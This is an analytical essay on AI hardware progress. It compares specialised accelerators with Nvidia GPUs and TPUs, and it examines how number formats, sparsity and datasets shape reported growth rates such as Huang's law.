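The V100 could do 15 trillion operations per second on its ordinary 32-bit cores and 125 trillion on its 16-bit tensor cores. Several of the specialised features in Nvidia's GPUs appeared elsewhere first. Google's TPU had a large matrix unit and used 8-bit integers in 2015, and Google developed the BF16 format. Dally helped design two experimental accelerators that skipped zeros, in 2016 and 2017, before Nvidia sold a GPU that did so.

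Copying by GPU designers limits how far specialised chips can get ahead, even with a steady supply of new ideas. Suppose designers of specialised chips find improvements worth a factor of 1.5 every year, and GPU designers copy each one two years later. The specialised chip stays two years of improvements ahead, a factor of 1.5² = 2.25. That lead may matter a great deal to buyers, but it doesn't grow, because both kinds of chip improve by a factor of 1.5 a year. For the lead to grow, specialised chips would need a continuing supply of ideas that GPUs can't adopt. One such idea is to leave out caches and ordinary cores, which a GPU needs for other programs, but this provides only a one-time gain.

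An Nvidia experiment seems to show that much larger gains remain. Dally describes a tiny test chip for running transformers that reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt. That is 17 times the efficiency of the H100, whose highest advertised 8-bit speed of 4,000 trillion operations per second at 700 watts works out to 5.7 trillion operations per second per watt.

Much of that gap does not come from leaving out GPU features. The test chip used 4-bit numbers, and half of its inputs were zeros. It also ran at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range, which extends to 1.05. Energy per operation falls roughly with the square of the voltage, so running at 0.46 volts instead of 1.05 alone cuts it by about a factor of five. But it also slows the clock from 1,760 million cycles per second to 152 million, and a designer would need almost 12 times as many arithmetic units to make up the difference.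 The H100's 700 watts also power its external memory and its links to other GPUs. Dally presents such accelerators as testbeds for future GPU cores, so Nvidia would presumably put any lasting advantage into a GPU.

### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tested the more general claim that specialisation is a one-off gain. Their method separates the part of a chip's progress that comes from better transistors from the part that comes from better design. They call the second part the chip specialisation return and calculate it by dividing:

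gain from design = total gain ÷ gain expected from the transistors alone

Between late 2012 and 2016, the speed per square millimetre of Bitcoin-mining chips, which compute the same function over and over, rose 510-fold. The move from 130-nanometre to 16-nanometre manufacturing processes over the same period should by itself have raised this figure 307-fold. Design therefore contributed a factor of 510/307, or about 1.7.

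The hard part is estimating the gain expected from transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff fitted curves to data from the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The curves predict how many transistors a chip has from its area and manufacturing process and, given its power limit, how many it can use at once. The power limit makes a big difference for large chips. An 800-square-millimetre chip on a 5-nanometre process should have about 1,000 times the throughput of a small 45-nanometre chip, but only about 300 times if it can draw no more than 800 watts.

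They applied the method to four uses of specialised hardware, including running image-recognition networks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure after manufacture.

| Use | Type of chip | Total gain in speed | Gain from design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | fixed-function chips | 510 times | 1.7 times |
| Video decoding | fixed-function chips | up to 64 times | below 1 for the fastest chips |
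| Game graphics | GPUs | up to 16 times | 1.0–1.6 times |
| Image recognition | FPGAs | 9–24 times | up to 6 times |

A figure below 1 means a chip got less out of each transistor than the oldest chip in the comparison. One of the newest video decoders, for instance, had about 36 times as many transistors as the oldest. GPUs gained almost nothing from design over five generations of manufacturing, and the first GPU designs on a new process usually made worse use of their transistors than the last designs on the old one.

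Bitcoin mining also shows how large the one-off gain can be. The best mining chips were about 600,000 times faster per square millimetre than the CPU that Fuchs and Wentzlaff used as a baseline, but only about 600 times faster than the first mining chip. Moving from a CPU to a dedicated chip therefore made mining about 1,000 times faster per square millimetre. Later design ideas added far less, and the best one they mention, a way to overlap two loops of the calculation, made miners 20% faster.

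They explain the pattern by the limited number of ways to arrange a given calculation in hardware. Every calculation has a longest chain of steps that each depend on the previous result, and no chip can finish before it has run that chain. There is also a maximum number of steps that can run at the same time, and arithmetic units beyond that number sit idle. Designers of a chip for one fixed calculation soon get close to both limits. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip researchers, calls this computational confinement. It adds that running more steps at once is not a lasting source of progress either, because it requires more transistors and the power to run them.

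Fuchs and Wentzlaff simulated accelerators for 16 calculations, including matrix multiplication, on manufacturing processes from 45 to 5 nanometres. Dividing the work among parallel units gave most of the speed, and smaller transistors gave most of the energy savings.

Neural networks fit the argument less well than Bitcoin does. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices involves 69 billion multiplications that don't depend on one another, so designers are nowhere near running out of parallel work. Neural networks can also tolerate rounded numbers and skipped weights, whereas a Bitcoin miner must compute its function exactly, and researchers keep changing the networks. These differences may explain why image recognition had the largest design gains in the study. Some of the image-recognition designs used a mathematical shortcut that reduces the number of multiplications. Fuchs and Wentzlaff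 expected these gains to level off as the field matured, and found that the fastest designs were already ahead because they used more of the FPGA.

Dally credits better manufacturing with a factor of only about 2.5 in Nvidia's thousandfold gain in peak inference speed over a decade. Most of the rest came from design changes, namely narrower numbers and larger instructions. Design can thus contribute far more to neural-network chips than it did to video decoders. But each of these changes was a one-time step, and most of them happened in GPUs.

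The study's measure also understates the importance of design. To keep the return constant, designers must still find uses for each new batch of transistors, which CPU designers largely failed to do. Fuchs and Wentzlaff acknowledge that even a constant return takes new architectures and programming methods.

They then projected how much further each use could improve, assuming that 5-nanometre transistors, which were not yet on the market, would be the last. In their optimistic estimates, performance rises in proportion to what the transistors can do, and in their pessimistic ones it rises only with the logarithm of that.

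| Use | Further gain in speed | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | 2–20 times | 1.4–5 times |
| Video decoding | 3–130 times | 1.2–14 times |
| Game graphics | 1.4–2.5 times | 1.4–1.7 times |
| Image recognition on FPGAs | 2.1–3.4 times | 2.7–3.5 times |

These limits are the "accelerator wall" in the paper's title. Some of the ranges are too wide to be of much use as forecasts, and the FPGA estimates rest on only four years of data. The assumption about when transistors would stop improving has already proved wrong, since factories now make 3-nanometre chips. But longer progress in transistors would delay the wall for both specialised chips and GPUs.

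### The energy spent on moving data

Better arithmetic circuits can save only the energy that goes into arithmetic. If moving data takes 80% of a chip's energy, even arithmetic that used no energy would improve efficiency by just a quarter.

How much energy goes into moving data depends on how often the chip uses each number it loads. By Dally's figures, reading a 16-bit weight from a mobile device's main memory takes 320 pJ, and a 16-bit multiply-add takes 1.5 pJ. Ignoring everything else on the chip, that gives:

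| Uses of each weight per load | Memory energy per multiply-add (pJ) | Arithmetic energy (pJ) | Gain if arithmetic were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (writing text for one user) | 320 | 1.5 | 1.005 times |
| 300 (300 tokens together) | 1.07 | 1.5 | 2.4 times |
| 4,096 (a large training batch) | 0.08 | 1.5 | 20 times |

Data-centre chips use memory that needs less energy per bit, which would raise the first two gains somewhat, but a better multiplier is still almost useless for generating text for a single user. In training, the main memory hardly matters, and the last row suggests plenty of room for better arithmetic.

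The room for improvement is smaller than that, because data also has to move within the chip. Reading a 32-bit word from a large on-chip memory takes about 50 pJ, ten times as much as reading it from a small memory next to the arithmetic units. In Dally's breakdown of the energy used by a neural-network accelerator, no category, including arithmetic, takes more than 47%, so eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would not have doubled the chip's efficiency.

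The memory argument is a good one against expecting much from faster multipliers, but specialised chips can also save on data movement, which is largely why systolic arrays exist. In one of Nvidia's design studies, a better schedule for moving data between several levels of on-chip memory improved energy efficiency by 43%. Designers can therefore still improve efficiency, but they have to work on the part of the chip that benefits least from smaller transistors.

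### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of GPUs

In December 2025, two researchers who specialise in making AI run efficiently disagreed publicly about how much more hardware can improve. One was Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, who is known for methods that store a model's weights in fewer bits. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully".

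Dettmers begins his argument with memory. A larger memory holds more data, but its contents are on average further from the arithmetic units and take longer to reach. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but do less to shorten this distance, and memory now fills almost all of a chip's area. Dettmers writes that a company could easily build a chip with a peak of 10 exaFLOP/s (10¹⁹ operations per second), but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

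He then claims that GPU performance per dollar reached its maximum around 2018, and that GPU makers have since relied on features they can add only once. His list has six:

- 16-bit numbers
- tensor cores
- high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in stacks
- a unit that moves blocks of data without occupying the cores
- 8-bit numbers
- 4-bit numbers

Dettmers thinks this list is complete. He researched the best ways to store weights in few bits, and he says chip makers have already adopted the results. Any further change of format would either save memory but slow computation, or speed up computation but use more memory. He thinks companies can still improve how they connect GPUs within a rack or a data centre, but expects these improvements to run out in 2026 or 2027.

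According to Dally's slides, the P100 already had 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016, and tensor cores followed in 2017, so half of the one-off features Dettmers lists came before the supposed peak in 2018. If such features were already driving progress before then, needing more of them afterwards is not in itself a sign of decline. The case for decline depends on whether they have run out. Dettmers has a strong point about number formats, because designers can't keep halving 4 bits for long.

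Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Recent training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often reach only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and inference often stays below 10%. Fu expects large gains from designing software and hardware together and from training in 4-bit numbers. He also points out that today's models were trained on older hardware, so they don't yet reflect the effect of clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs.

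Dettmers and Fu disagree less than their titles suggest. Dettmers is mostly discussing how fast peak performance can rise, and Fu is discussing how far below it companies operate. If training runs went from 20% to 45% utilisation, about what some earlier GPU runs achieved, the same chips would do 2.25 times as much work. By most estimates that is worth more than a year of hardware progress, but it too is a one-off gain, and utilisation can't exceed 100%. Dettmers also treats the gain from 4-bit numbers as already taken, because GPUs have the circuits for them, while Fu treats it as still to come, because few models have used them in training. When The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) brought the two together a month later, Dettmers again stressed the overhead of moving data, and Fu the performance that better software could recover.

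Neither argument favours specialised chips in particular. TPUs depend on the same memory technology as GPUs and can't reduce numerical precision any further than GPUs can. If GPUs did stall, rivals could catch up, and Dettmers thinks Huawei's Ascend chips are already good enough for inference. But those rivals would then face the same limits. Specialised chips might still gain from better utilisation, because a GPU running at 20% of its peak, as in Fu's figures, leaves room for up to a fivefold speedup, far more than the factor of 1.27 in Dally's table. A chip that kept its arithmetic units busier could achieve part of that speedup, but so could a GPU with better software.

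### Chips since 2019

GPUs have improved since the first of these warnings. The V100 of 2017 peaked at 125 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic at 300 watts. The H100 reaches about 1,000 teraFLOP/s in the same format at 700 watts, not counting sparsity. That is about eight times the speed and 3.4 times the speed per watt.

The H100 uses a 5-nanometre process, the last one in the projections by Fuchs and Wentzlaff. Its efficiency gain is about twice the maximum they projected for game graphics, but within their range for image recognition on FPGAs. Neither comparison is a fair test, since they made no projection for neural networks on GPUs. Still, the comparisons suggest that estimates from a mature use like graphics are too pessimistic for neural networks.

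GPUs also got faster at actual training. MLPerf is an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. Dally reports that H100s were up to 6.7 times faster on it than A100s had been two and a half years earlier. Better software alone had made the A100s up to 2.5 times faster by then, which supports Fu's view that new chips start out far below their potential. These results don't directly refute Dettmers, whose claim is about performance per dollar. But an H100 would have to cost eight times as much as a V100 to cancel out the gain in peak speed on that measure.

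Chip designers also have more ideas left than Dettmers's list implies. Dally wrote in 2022 that GPU inference performance was doubling every year and described how Nvidia might keep this up. Better manufacturing could contribute a factor of 2 to 2.5. New circuits could cut the energy needed to send data across a chip by a factor of four. Today's GPUs skip half the weights, and future ones might skip 75% or 90%, which would reduce the arithmetic by a further factor of two or five. Storing numbers as logarithms would turn each multiplication into an addition, though adding the results would become harder.

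Excluding new number formats, the largest of these figures and the 43% from better data scheduling multiply to 2.5 × 4 × 5 × 1.43, or about 70, enough for six years of annual doubling. The real total would be much lower, because sending data is only part of a chip's energy use and skipping zeros rarely saves as much as it should. Dally says the irregular pattern of the remaining work easily cancels the benefit, and that the two experimental accelerators built around sparsity gained only marginally once he counted the whole system.

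## How the choice of FLOPS, TOPS and precision changes the trend

Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, has a peak speed of either 19.5 trillion or 2,496 trillion operations per second, depending on which operations one counts. The second figure is 128 times the first, a gain that would take 14 years if chip speed doubled every two years. An unnoticed change of unit can therefore look like more than a decade of hardware progress. The best-known comparison between a TPU and a GPU mixed units in this way, since Google ran the first TPU on 8-bit integers and the K80 GPU on 32-bit numbers.

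### The many speeds of one chip

In *NVIDIA Ampere Architecture In-Depth*, Nvidia (2020) lists these peak speeds for the A100:

| Number format and circuit | Trillion operations per second | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 19.5 | |
| TF32, tensor cores | 156 | 8 times |
| FP16 or BF16, tensor cores | 312 | 2 times |
| INT8, tensor cores | 624 | 2 times |
| INT4, tensor cores | 1,248 | 2 times |
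| INT4, tensor cores, with sparsity | 2,496 | 2 times |

The first figure comes from 6,912 ordinary cores, each doing one multiply-add (two operations) per cycle at 1.41 billion cycles per second. The chip also has 432 tensor cores, each doing 256 multiply-adds per cycle on 16-bit numbers. Together they do 110,592 multiply-adds per cycle, 16 times as many as the ordinary cores, which gives the 312 in the third row.

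TF32 runs at half that rate. Despite its name, it has only 19 bits: a sign bit, the 8 exponent bits of FP32 and the 10 mantissa bits of FP16. The tensor core reads FP32 numbers, multiplies them at this lower precision and returns an FP32 result. The eightfold gain in the second row therefore combines a faster circuit with less exact multiplication. The circuit alone gives a fourfold gain, as shown by comparing FP16 on the tensor cores with FP16 on the ordinary cores, which run at 78 trillion operations per second.

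Speed doubles each time the number of bits is halved, from 16 to 8 and again from 8 to 4. The multiplier shrinks by more than half each time. By Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules, over 15 times the 0.2 picojoules needed for two 8-bit integers, though they have only four times as many bits. But the chip also has to move the numbers, and the wiring for that shrinks only in proportion to the number of bits.

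The last doubling comes from structured sparsity. Nvidia's recipe is to train the network with all its weights, remove half of them in the required pattern, and then train the rest a little more to recover the lost accuracy. Nvidia reports almost no loss of accuracy on dozens of networks. Because the network is fully trained before any weights are removed, the recipe speeds up only inference. In 2020 Nvidia still described faster training through sparsity as an active area of research.

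This table leaves out the A100's lowest and highest speeds, which are 9.7 trillion operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic on its ordinary cores and 4,992 trillion on single bits.

The choice of row also changes how fast GPUs seem to improve. The A100 replaced the V100 of 2017, and Nvidia's own comparison of the two supports at least four growth rates:

| What is compared | V100 | A100 | Gain | Implied doubling time |
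|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 15.7 | 19.5 | 1.25 times | 9 years |
| FP16, tensor cores | 125 | 312 | 2.5 times | 2.3 years |
| INT8 | 62 | 624 | 10 times | 0.9 years |
| INT8, with sparsity on the A100 | 62 | 1,248 | 20 times | 0.7 years |

All four figures are arithmetically correct, but the INT8 rows overstate the A100's improvement because the V100's tensor cores could not process 8-bit integers. An 8-bit model could have run in FP16 on those tensor cores in 2017 at 125 trillion operations per second, so the practical gain was at most fivefold without sparsity.

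### Huang's law

The most widely quoted growth rate for AI chips, known as Huang's law after Nvidia's chief executive, depends heavily on such changes of unit. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), an article on Nvidia's blog, reports that single-GPU inference performance rose a thousandfold in a decade.

That column, from 2020, defined the law as AI chips more than doubling in performance every two years. As evidence, it cited Dally's figure of a 317-fold gain between November 2012 and May 2020, as quoted in The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*. Doubling every two years would have given only a 13-fold gain over that period. A 317-fold gain means doubling every 11 months, which is much faster than the rate in the definition.

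Dally's 2023 chart extends the series to the H100. The vertical axis is labelled as 8-bit integer operations, but the first two points are speeds for 32-bit numbers and the next two are speeds for 16-bit numbers. The data sheets make it possible to separate the changes of format and circuit from the rest:

| GPU | Speed on the chart | Gain over previous GPU | Part from a new format or feature | Remaining gain |
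|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | 3.94 | | | |
| M40 | 6.84 | 1.7 | none | 1.7 |
| P100 | 21.2 | 3.1 | 2 (32 to 16 bits) | 1.5 |
| V100 | 125 | 5.9 | 4 (tensor cores) | 1.5 |
| Quadro RTX 8000 | 261 | 2.1 | 2 (16 to 8 bits) | 1.0 |
| A100 | 1,248 | 4.8 | 2 (sparsity) | 2.4 |
| H100 | 4,000 | 3.2 | none | 3.2 |
| Whole period | | 1,015 | 32 | 32 |

The thousandfold gain is the product of two factors of about 32. One comes from four changes that Nvidia could make only once each. The other amounts to a doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law. Some of that second factor came from raising the chips' rated power from 300 to 700 watts.

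Dally divides the gain differently:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Number representation | about 16 |
| Complex instructions, such as those of tensor cores | about 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 5 nanometres | about 2.5 |
| Sparsity | about 2 |

The factors in Dally's list multiply to 1,000. The factor of 16 for number representation is four times the gain the data sheets show for going from 32 to 8 bits. It is probably an estimate of how much more efficient the arithmetic itself became, because it nearly matches the 15-fold energy saving in multiplication. The list has no entry for higher power, so the other factors must include its effect.

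Only the H100's speed can be recounted in fixed units, because the K20X had neither tensor cores nor 16-bit arithmetic. Every row therefore starts from the K20X's speed of 3.94. The other speeds come from Nvidia's H100 specifications, which list tensor-core speeds with sparsity. Dense speeds, those without sparsity, are half as high.

| What is counted on the H100 | Speed | Gain over the K20X | Doubling time over ten years |
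|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 67 | 17 times | 2.4 years |
| 16-bit, tensor cores, dense | 990 | 250 times | 1.3 years |
| 8-bit, tensor cores, dense | 1,979 | 500 times | 1.1 years |
| 8-bit, tensor cores, with sparsity | 3,958 | 1,000 times | 1.0 years |

The right row depends on the user. A company that runs a trained model in 8 bits, with half its weights removed, can in principle get the full thousandfold gain. A company that trains in BF16 gets a 250-fold gain. The 17-fold figure applies to programs that can't use tensor cores. Even an old FP32 training program can usually use them. On the H100, it could run in TF32 at about 495 trillion operations per second, a 125-fold gain.

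A fair comparison between specialised hardware and GPUs has to use the GPU's own neural-network circuits. Taking the FP32 row as the GPU trend and comparing it with a TPU's 8-bit speed would make specialised chips seem to be pulling far ahead. Much of that apparent lead would also exist within a single H100, whose tensor cores do dense 16-bit arithmetic 15 times as fast as its ordinary cores do FP32.

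### The 2024 version of the law

Nvidia later changed the first and last GPUs in the series. At the Computex trade show in 2024, it claimed a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the first figure is for FP16 and the second for FP4 with sparsity. They also object that the series contains only five GPUs or GPU generations, while their own dataset has 102 GPUs.

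Without sparsity, the B200's FP4 figure is 10,000 teraFLOPS. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so the equivalent FP16 figure is about 2,500, or 130 times the P100's. The B200 also joins two large chips in one package, so the gain per chip is about 66-fold.

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's version of Huang's law implies growth of 138% a year, a doubling every 0.8 years. The fastest rate they find in their own data is 73% a year, for 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity. Mixing precisions thus nearly doubles the estimated annual rate. Over eight years, growth at 73% gives a factor of 80, compared with 1,000 under Huang's law.

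Their more important objection is to forecasting from a trend that relies on reducing the number of bits. Chip designers can't keep doing that, so the trend must slow down. Their own 16-bit series partly shares the problem, since it uses 32-bit speeds for GPUs made before 2016. They defend this by saying that those GPUs had no faster way to do 16-bit work. That makes the series a fair record of the speeds users could get, but its growth rate still includes the one-off gains from FP16 and tensor cores.

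US export rules offer one way to put different formats on a common scale. They rate chips by total processing performance, which is the dense speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits:

- A100 in FP16: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- A100 in INT8: 624 × 8 = 4,992
- A100 in INT4: 1,248 × 4 = 4,992

The 2022 rules set a threshold of 4,800, which the A100 just exceeded in each of these formats. On this scale, the K20X scores 126 and the H100 about 15,800, so the gain is 125-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

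This measure also has a weakness, because it treats an 8-bit operation as half as valuable as a 16-bit one. If a model works equally well in 8 bits, switching from 16 doubles the work done but leaves the score unchanged. The score also differs between formats when a designer favours one of them. Del Sozzo and colleagues list Nvidia's B300 at 4,500 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 14,000 trillion in FP4, a ratio of 3.1 where 2 used to be normal. Its score is therefore 36,000 in FP8 and 56,000 in FP4.

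According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, Nvidia's B300 does over 50% more FP4 operations per second than the B200, partly because Nvidia replaced many of the 64-bit arithmetic units with 4-bit and 6-bit ones. This change helps AI companies but makes the chip worse for many scientific users. A trend line drawn through the fastest format on each chip includes the gain in FP4 speed but leaves out the loss in 64-bit speed.

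The gap between formats grows again with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell (which includes the B200 and B300). SemiAnalysis puts Rubin's dense FP4 and FP8 speeds at about 3.5 times those of the Blackwell-based GB200, but its FP16 speed at only 1.6 times. Neither figure supports the claim in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia resets the economics of AI factories, again* (2026) that Nvidia now improves performance fivefold every year. A gain that large would have to come partly from faster memory, better software or more chips working together.

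### The dispute over the TPU v5e

Mixed units caused most of the confusion in the argument about TPUs that followed *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*. The post's author had claimed in a comment that TPUs were already "leaping above the GPU trend" in operations per dollar. The claim was based on the TPU v5e, which Google had just announced.

A critic replied that Nvidia dominated both the market and independent benchmarks, and that nobody had yet benchmarked the v5e independently. The critic also quoted AIwire (2023), which compared the v5e with the older TPU v4. The v4 reached 275 trillion operations per second. The v5e reached 393 trillion in INT8, 43% more than the v4, but only 197 trillion in BF16, 28% less than the v4. AIwire took these figures as a sign that Google meant the v5e for inference.

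The author answered with a table of operations per dollar:

| Chip | Stated format | Trillion operations per second | Price | Billion operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | FP8 | 82.58 | $1,600 | 52 |
| AMD RX 7600 | FP8 | 21.5 | $270 | 80 |
| TPU v5e | INT8 | 393 | $4,730 (estimated) | 83 |

The TPU leads here by only 4%, and its price is a guess. Estimates based on hourly rental rates and other sources ranged from $3,000 to $6,000.

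The speeds of the two graphics cards are a bigger problem, because neither is an FP8 speed. The RX 7600's figure is its 32-bit speed, and the RTX 4090's is the speed of its ordinary cores, as Nvidia's white paper on that generation confirms. The RTX 4090's tensor cores do 661 trillion FP8 operations per second, eight times as many. The table therefore compares the TPU's matrix unit with the part of each GPU that a neural network would use least.

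While preparing a reply, the author also found that the H100 could do 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At a price of $30,603, that is 129 billion per dollar. The author accepted that this put the H100 ahead of the TPU and added the chip to the table in the original post. But the H100's figure assumes sparsity and the TPU's doesn't, so the concession went too far. Here is the same comparison with dense speeds for all three chips, taking the TPU's speeds from Google Cloud's *TPU v5e* and counting only 16-bit operations that keep their running totals in 32 bits:

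| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed | Per dollar (billion) | Dense 16-bit speed | Per dollar (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 661 | 413 | 165 | 103 |
| TPU v5e | 393 | 83 | 197 | 42 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 65 | 990 | 32 |

The TPU delivers almost 30% more performance per dollar than the H100 in both formats, and it would stay ahead at any price below about $6,080, slightly above the top of its estimated price range. In 8-bit arithmetic, the RTX 4090 delivers five times as much performance per dollar as the TPU, which would have to cost about $950 to match it.

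The critic had made the point about the RTX 4090, but claimed a lead of about an order of magnitude, which is correct only if the GPU's figure includes sparsity. The critic's price of $1,500 affects the comparison less, because it is close to the $1,599 launch price given in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Ada Lovelace GPU Secrets*.

The RTX 4090's peak speed is 661 trillion operations per second for dense FP8 and dense INT8, but also for FP16 with sparsity and 16-bit running totals. Tom's Hardware's table gives 661 as the card's FP16 speed. Dense FP16 work with 32-bit running totals, the usual practice in training, can reach at most 165, a quarter as much.

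Training large models also takes memory and fast links between chips, so a gaming card's lead in operations per dollar doesn't make it the best choice for that work. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, and the H100 has 80. The RTX 4090 connects to other chips through a standard PCIe Gen4 slot, which carries 64 gigabytes per second according to Nvidia's A100 data sheet. The TPU v5e's links to other TPUs carry 400 gigabytes per second, and the H100's links to other GPUs carry 900. Buyers pay for these faster links because a large model has to run on many chips at once.

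So the original claim was partly right about the H100 and wrong about GPUs in general. It also couldn't have established a trend, because a lower estimated price per operation for one TPU than for one GPU in 2023 doesn't show which is improving faster. Better price data would help but remain hard to get. Epoch AI's later dataset on performance per dollar covers the v5e and 23 other chips, but it uses a single price throughout for some of them and so misses any later price cuts.

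### When a lower-precision operation counts as progress

Counting an 8-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one is fair if the model turns out equally good after the same number of operations. The move from 32 to 16 bits met this condition when Google adopted BF16, and by 2020 Nvidia recommended 16-bit formats for the fastest training. The 250-fold gain from the K20X to the H100 is therefore a better measure of past progress in training hardware than the 17-fold gain.

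A new number format often speeds up training by less than the data sheet suggests. Suppose a format doubles the speed of matrix multiplication, which takes 80% of a training run's time, and the other 20% has to stay in the old format. The run then takes 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6 of the original time, a speedup of 1.67. If the model also needs 10% more training steps to reach the same quality, the speedup falls to 1.67/1.1, or about 1.5, compared with the factor of two on the data sheet.

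Operations per second are a misleading measure when the format doesn't suit the task. An A100 can perform 2,496 trillion INT4 operations per second, but someone training a model in BF16 is limited to 312 trillion. A comparison with an older chip is also misleading if that chip could have done the same work faster in another format, as the V100 could.

Forecasts should treat speed gains from lower precision more cautiously than accounts of past progress do. Between 2012 and 2024, the fastest format on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs went from 32 bits to 4. Those three halvings would have added about 19% a year to speed if each one doubled it. This may have been real progress for users whose models tolerated the lower precision. But only two more halvings are possible before reaching a single bit, and few models have been trained even at 4 bits. At the past pace, those two halvings would take eight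 years and increase speed by at most a factor of four.

### Checks for a claimed speed-up

On an earnings call in August 2025, Nvidia said that its GB300 was 10 to 50 times more energy-efficient than the H100's generation, depending on the configuration and the use of FP4. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that the company gave no workload, configuration or level of accuracy. A reader can't evaluate such a claim without answers to questions like these:

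1. **Are both speeds for the same number format?** Each halving of the bits usually doubles the speed.
2. **Does either figure assume sparsity?** If only one does, the comparison is off by a factor of two.
3. **Do both figures come from the chips' fastest suitable circuits?** On the A100, using tensor cores for FP16 makes a fourfold difference.
4. **Can the model do the job in that format?** The answer may be yes for inference and no for training.
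5. **Does "one chip" mean the same amount of silicon and power?** A B200 contains two large chips, and an H100 may draw more than twice the power of a K20X.
6. **Are the speeds peaks or measurements?** Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia calculates peaks at a clock speed its GPUs can hold only for a limited time.
7. **Are the prices of the same kind?** A list price, a price estimated from rental rates and a manufacturer's own cost can differ several-fold.

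## How fast GPUs, TPUs and other chips have improved

Between 2017 and 2024, the peak speeds of Google's fastest TPU and Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPU each grew by about 54% a year in dense 16-bit arithmetic, doubling every 1.6 years. Estimates from studies that cover more chips or a longer period range from 20% to almost 70% a year, mainly because the studies treat tensor cores differently.

### Two datasets and two growth rates

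Epoch AI has the broadest dataset, with specifications for over 180 AI accelerators. It includes any chip that somebody used to train a notable model or that its maker clearly designed for machine learning, so it covers GPUs, TPUs and Chinese accelerators. Epoch AI finds that speed in 16-bit operations has grown 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, and 32-bit speed has followed a similar trend.

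Tensor cores and new number formats provided further gains. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI estimated that tensor cores doing 16-bit arithmetic were on average about eight times as fast as the same chip doing ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI had tensor-core speeds for only eight chips, so it did not estimate how quickly those speeds had grown.

Del Sozzo and colleagues study 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They estimate annual growth by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each GPU's speed against its release year. 16-bit speed, which includes tensor cores from 2017 on, grew 62.3% a year, or 68.7% counting only the best GPU of each year.

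| Growth per year | Epoch AI | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 36% | 62% |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 30% | 41% |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 30% | 31% |
| Memory bandwidth | 19% | 23% |

The two studies differ most on 16-bit speed, and the tensor core probably explains most of that difference. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit circuits and tensor cores together made Nvidia's GPUs about ten times faster. A tenfold gain spread evenly over 18 years is about 14% a year (1.136^18 ≈ 10). Combining this with Epoch AI's rate of 36% a year gives 1.36 × 1.14 = 1.55, or 55% a year.

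A fitted line can exaggerate the jump further. If the jump comes near the middle of the period, the early points are all low and the late ones all high, so the line tilts more steeply to fit both groups. With evenly spaced chips and a tenfold jump after 10 of the 18 years, the jump alone would make the fitted line rise by 21% a year instead of 14%. That would raise Epoch AI's 36% a year to 64%, slightly more than Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

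They also blame the mix of chips in Epoch AI's data, where seldom-used devices have as much weight as popular ones. Some of the seldom-used devices were slow for their release dates. The Chinese company Moore Threads released an accelerator in December 2023 that does 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second, fewer than Nvidia's V100 did in 2017. But Nvidia sells slow data-centre cards too, and leaving those cards out raises Del Sozzo and colleagues' estimate by only six percentage points.

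Epoch AI's lower figure also includes some tensor-core speeds. Its 16-bit series lists the A100 at 78 trillion operations per second and the H100 at about 130 trillion, which are the speeds of their ordinary cores, but it lists the B200 at 2,200 trillion, the speed of its tensor cores. A few such entries at the end of a series raise the fitted growth rate. The estimate has also changed with the data. When Epoch AI launched the database with just over 100 chips, it estimated that raw operations per second were growing only about 20% a year.

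Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that using a single series is justified because ordinary cores and tensor cores compete for the same space on a chip. For a forecast, however, the lower rate is safer, because Nvidia can't repeat the gain it got from introducing the tensor core. Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that growth will continue at the rates they measured, because much of it came from short-term solutions such as lower precision and joining several chips in one package.

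### TPUs and Nvidia GPUs in the same unit

Neither growth rate shows whether specialised chips improve faster than GPUs, because Del Sozzo and colleagues leave out TPUs and Epoch AI combines them with other chips. But Epoch AI's table lists the 16-bit speed of the matrix units in both GPUs and TPUs, so the two can be compared directly. The speeds below are in dense teraFLOP/s and use the makers' more exact figures where Epoch AI rounds. They leave out two cheaper TPUs, the v4i and v5e.

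| Year | TPU | Speed | Nvidia GPU | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | v2 | 45 | V100 | 125 |
| 2018 | v3 | 123 | | |
| 2020 | | | A100 | 312 |
| 2021 | v4 | 275 | | |
| 2022 | | | H100 | 990 |
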